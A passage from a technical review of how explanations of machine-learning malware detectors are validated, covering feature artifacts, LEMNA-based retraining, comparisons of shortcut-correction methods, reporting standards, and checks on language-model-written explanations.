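Dropping features can remove useful information along with the artifact. *Bias in the Shadows* hid suspicious fields from a neural traffic classifier on six datasets. Setting addresses and port numbers to zero lowered accuracy on all six. Hiding the name of the requested server lowered accuracy on three and raised it slightly on the other three. *Bias in the Shadows* argues against removing such fields everywhere, since a server name can be a valid clue for recognising an app but a fragile one for recognising malware. The test data came from the same datasets as the training data, so these accuracies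 can't show whether hiding a field helps on other networks.

Rebalancing seems the best default for malware when it is possible, because it keeps the files and gives the detector direct evidence that the artifact doesn't matter. Malware researchers can often make counterexamples more easily than medical imaging researchers can, since renaming or packing a program doesn't change whether it is malicious. They must check that adding these files doesn't strengthen some other artifact, as it did with the cabinet headers.

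### Correcting errors with LEMNA

Guo and colleagues used explanations to create such examples automatically. For each file their PDF classifier got wrong, they selected the five features that, according to LEMNA, contributed most to the error. They made copies of the file with random values for those features, using 6 copies for each missed malicious file and 15 for each false alarm. They then added the copies to the training data and retrained the network so that the misleading features would lose influence.

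| 3,000 PDF files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files missed | 28 | 10 |
| False alarms | 13 | 5 |

The correction fixed many known errors without causing many new ones on the same files, but this doesn't show that the classifier got better at judging new PDFs. The errors they corrected evidently came from the test set, since the "before" figures match the error rates they report for that set and they don't mention a new one. The network therefore trained on about 360 near-copies of files it was then tested on again, each identical to the original in at least 130 of 135 features.

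Training time may also have contributed, because the original PDF network made 30 passes through its data and the corrected one made 40. Retraining for 40 passes without the extra copies would have been an easy control.

The method also doesn't distinguish artifacts from good clues. In one example, the classifier missed a malicious PDF because its author had disguised the JavaScript, and the absence of JavaScript was among the top five features. Randomising that feature may fix this error, but it also makes the network rely less on JavaScript, which is one of its more sensible clues. A person should check which clues the correction would weaken before applying it.

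### Which corrections hold up?

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has already learned a shortcut. They used synthetic squares, celebrity portraits (for two tasks), tissue samples from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles, but no malware. In all but the follicle data, they made the shortcut very strong and the counterexamples very rare, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in the smallest groups.

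They divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and averaged the accuracy over the groups, so that a network relying on the shortcut couldn't hide behind the common cases. Averaging their results again over all nine datasets gives:

| Correction | How it works | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 64.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% |
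| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal responses | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds altered images as counterexamples | 84.1% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes an image just enough to flip the network's prediction, then asks a teacher whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The method ranked first on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. On one version of the tissue data, accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.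 Delzer and Bender couldn't explain why.

Group DRO and P-ClArC gained less on average but improved results on every dataset. Both require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, as do deep feature reweighting and RR-ClArC. When the labels came from clustered heatmaps instead, RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier worse than no correction did (68.8% versus 72.5%). On four of the nine datasets, including the two portrait datasets in which the shortcut was the person's gender, the clusters were too poor to use.

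When a group had only two validation images, choosing the best version of a corrected network was partly luck. Malware collections are usually much larger, which should help the simpler methods in particular. Deep feature reweighting had only 8 images per group on most datasets, but on the follicle dataset, with 93 per group, it reached 82.7% and came second. The ranking may therefore not carry over to malware, but correcting a malware detector probably also requires enough counterexamples in both the training and the validation data.

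Another approach penalises a network during training for relying on features that someone has marked as irrelevant. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports better results with a new version of this method, even when the marks are noisy. It also warns that if a dataset has several shortcuts and only some are marked, the network may rely more on the others. The paper attributes this mainly to the search for shortcuts rather than the training method, which is fair, but with malware, finding the shortcuts takes most of the effort.

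### What a validation report should state

| Item | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Method and settings | Baseline, number of steps or altered copies, kernel width, and what replaces a removed feature |
| Files | How many, from which classes, sources and dates, and how someone chose them |
| Repeat runs | How many, what differed between them, and how far the top features agreed |
| Fidelity | How well the explanations match the detector, compared with random features |
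| Judges | Who called a feature an artifact, by what rule, and how often they agreed |
| Interventions | What changed, with detection and false positive rates before and after |

Perasso and colleagues do well on the first two items. They give the number and origin of the programs, the baseline and the number of steps, and they warn that other data or networks might change the results. But they tried only one baseline and didn't alter the files or retrain the networks, so their proposal to use the resulting score to choose which detector to deploy is premature.

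Papers should describe how they sampled the data for repeat runs, because the runs can be less independent than they seem. Mohammed and Zhang say that their five samples overlap as little as possible. But in the first mix, every sample had to include all 4,396 unpacked benign files in the collection, so only the malicious half could vary. Their counts also need checking. They report QQSV in at least 3,350 of those benign files in the text, but the table lists 3,018 for each of the four runs where the pattern was among the top three features. Publishing the counting script would let readers find out which number is right.

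### When a language model writes the explanation

Some systems now turn attributions into sentences for analysts. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes HuntGPT, which converts LIME or Shapley scores into text and lets operators ask follow-up questions about a predicted threat. This conversion adds another possible source of error, because the text may not match the attributions, which may already misrepresent the detector.

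*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* reports that a more efficient way of training the language model gives competitive explanation quality, with a model up to 81% smaller. This result compares language models, whereas validating a detector requires comparing each sentence of an explanation with how the detector responds when the feature in that sentence changes.

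*AsmRAG* has a more careful check, although it compares the text with the program's machine code and not with the process that produced the verdict. A language model judged each claim three times, and the majority judgement counted. Human experts also judged 200 of the claims, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). Claims about details such as loops and constants were almost never invented. The invented claims were mostly about behaviour, such as naming a protocol for contacting the attacker's server that wasn't visible in the code, and these are the claims most likely to convince a reader that a detector has learned a concept.

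When a language model writes an explanation from a list of attributions, a simple program could check whether each sentence names a feature on the list and gives the direction of its effect correctly. Another useful test would be to shuffle the attributions among the features before passing them to the language model. If it still writes much the same explanation of the file, the explanation comes from its general knowledge of malware, and an analyst can't use it to find out what the detector relies on.
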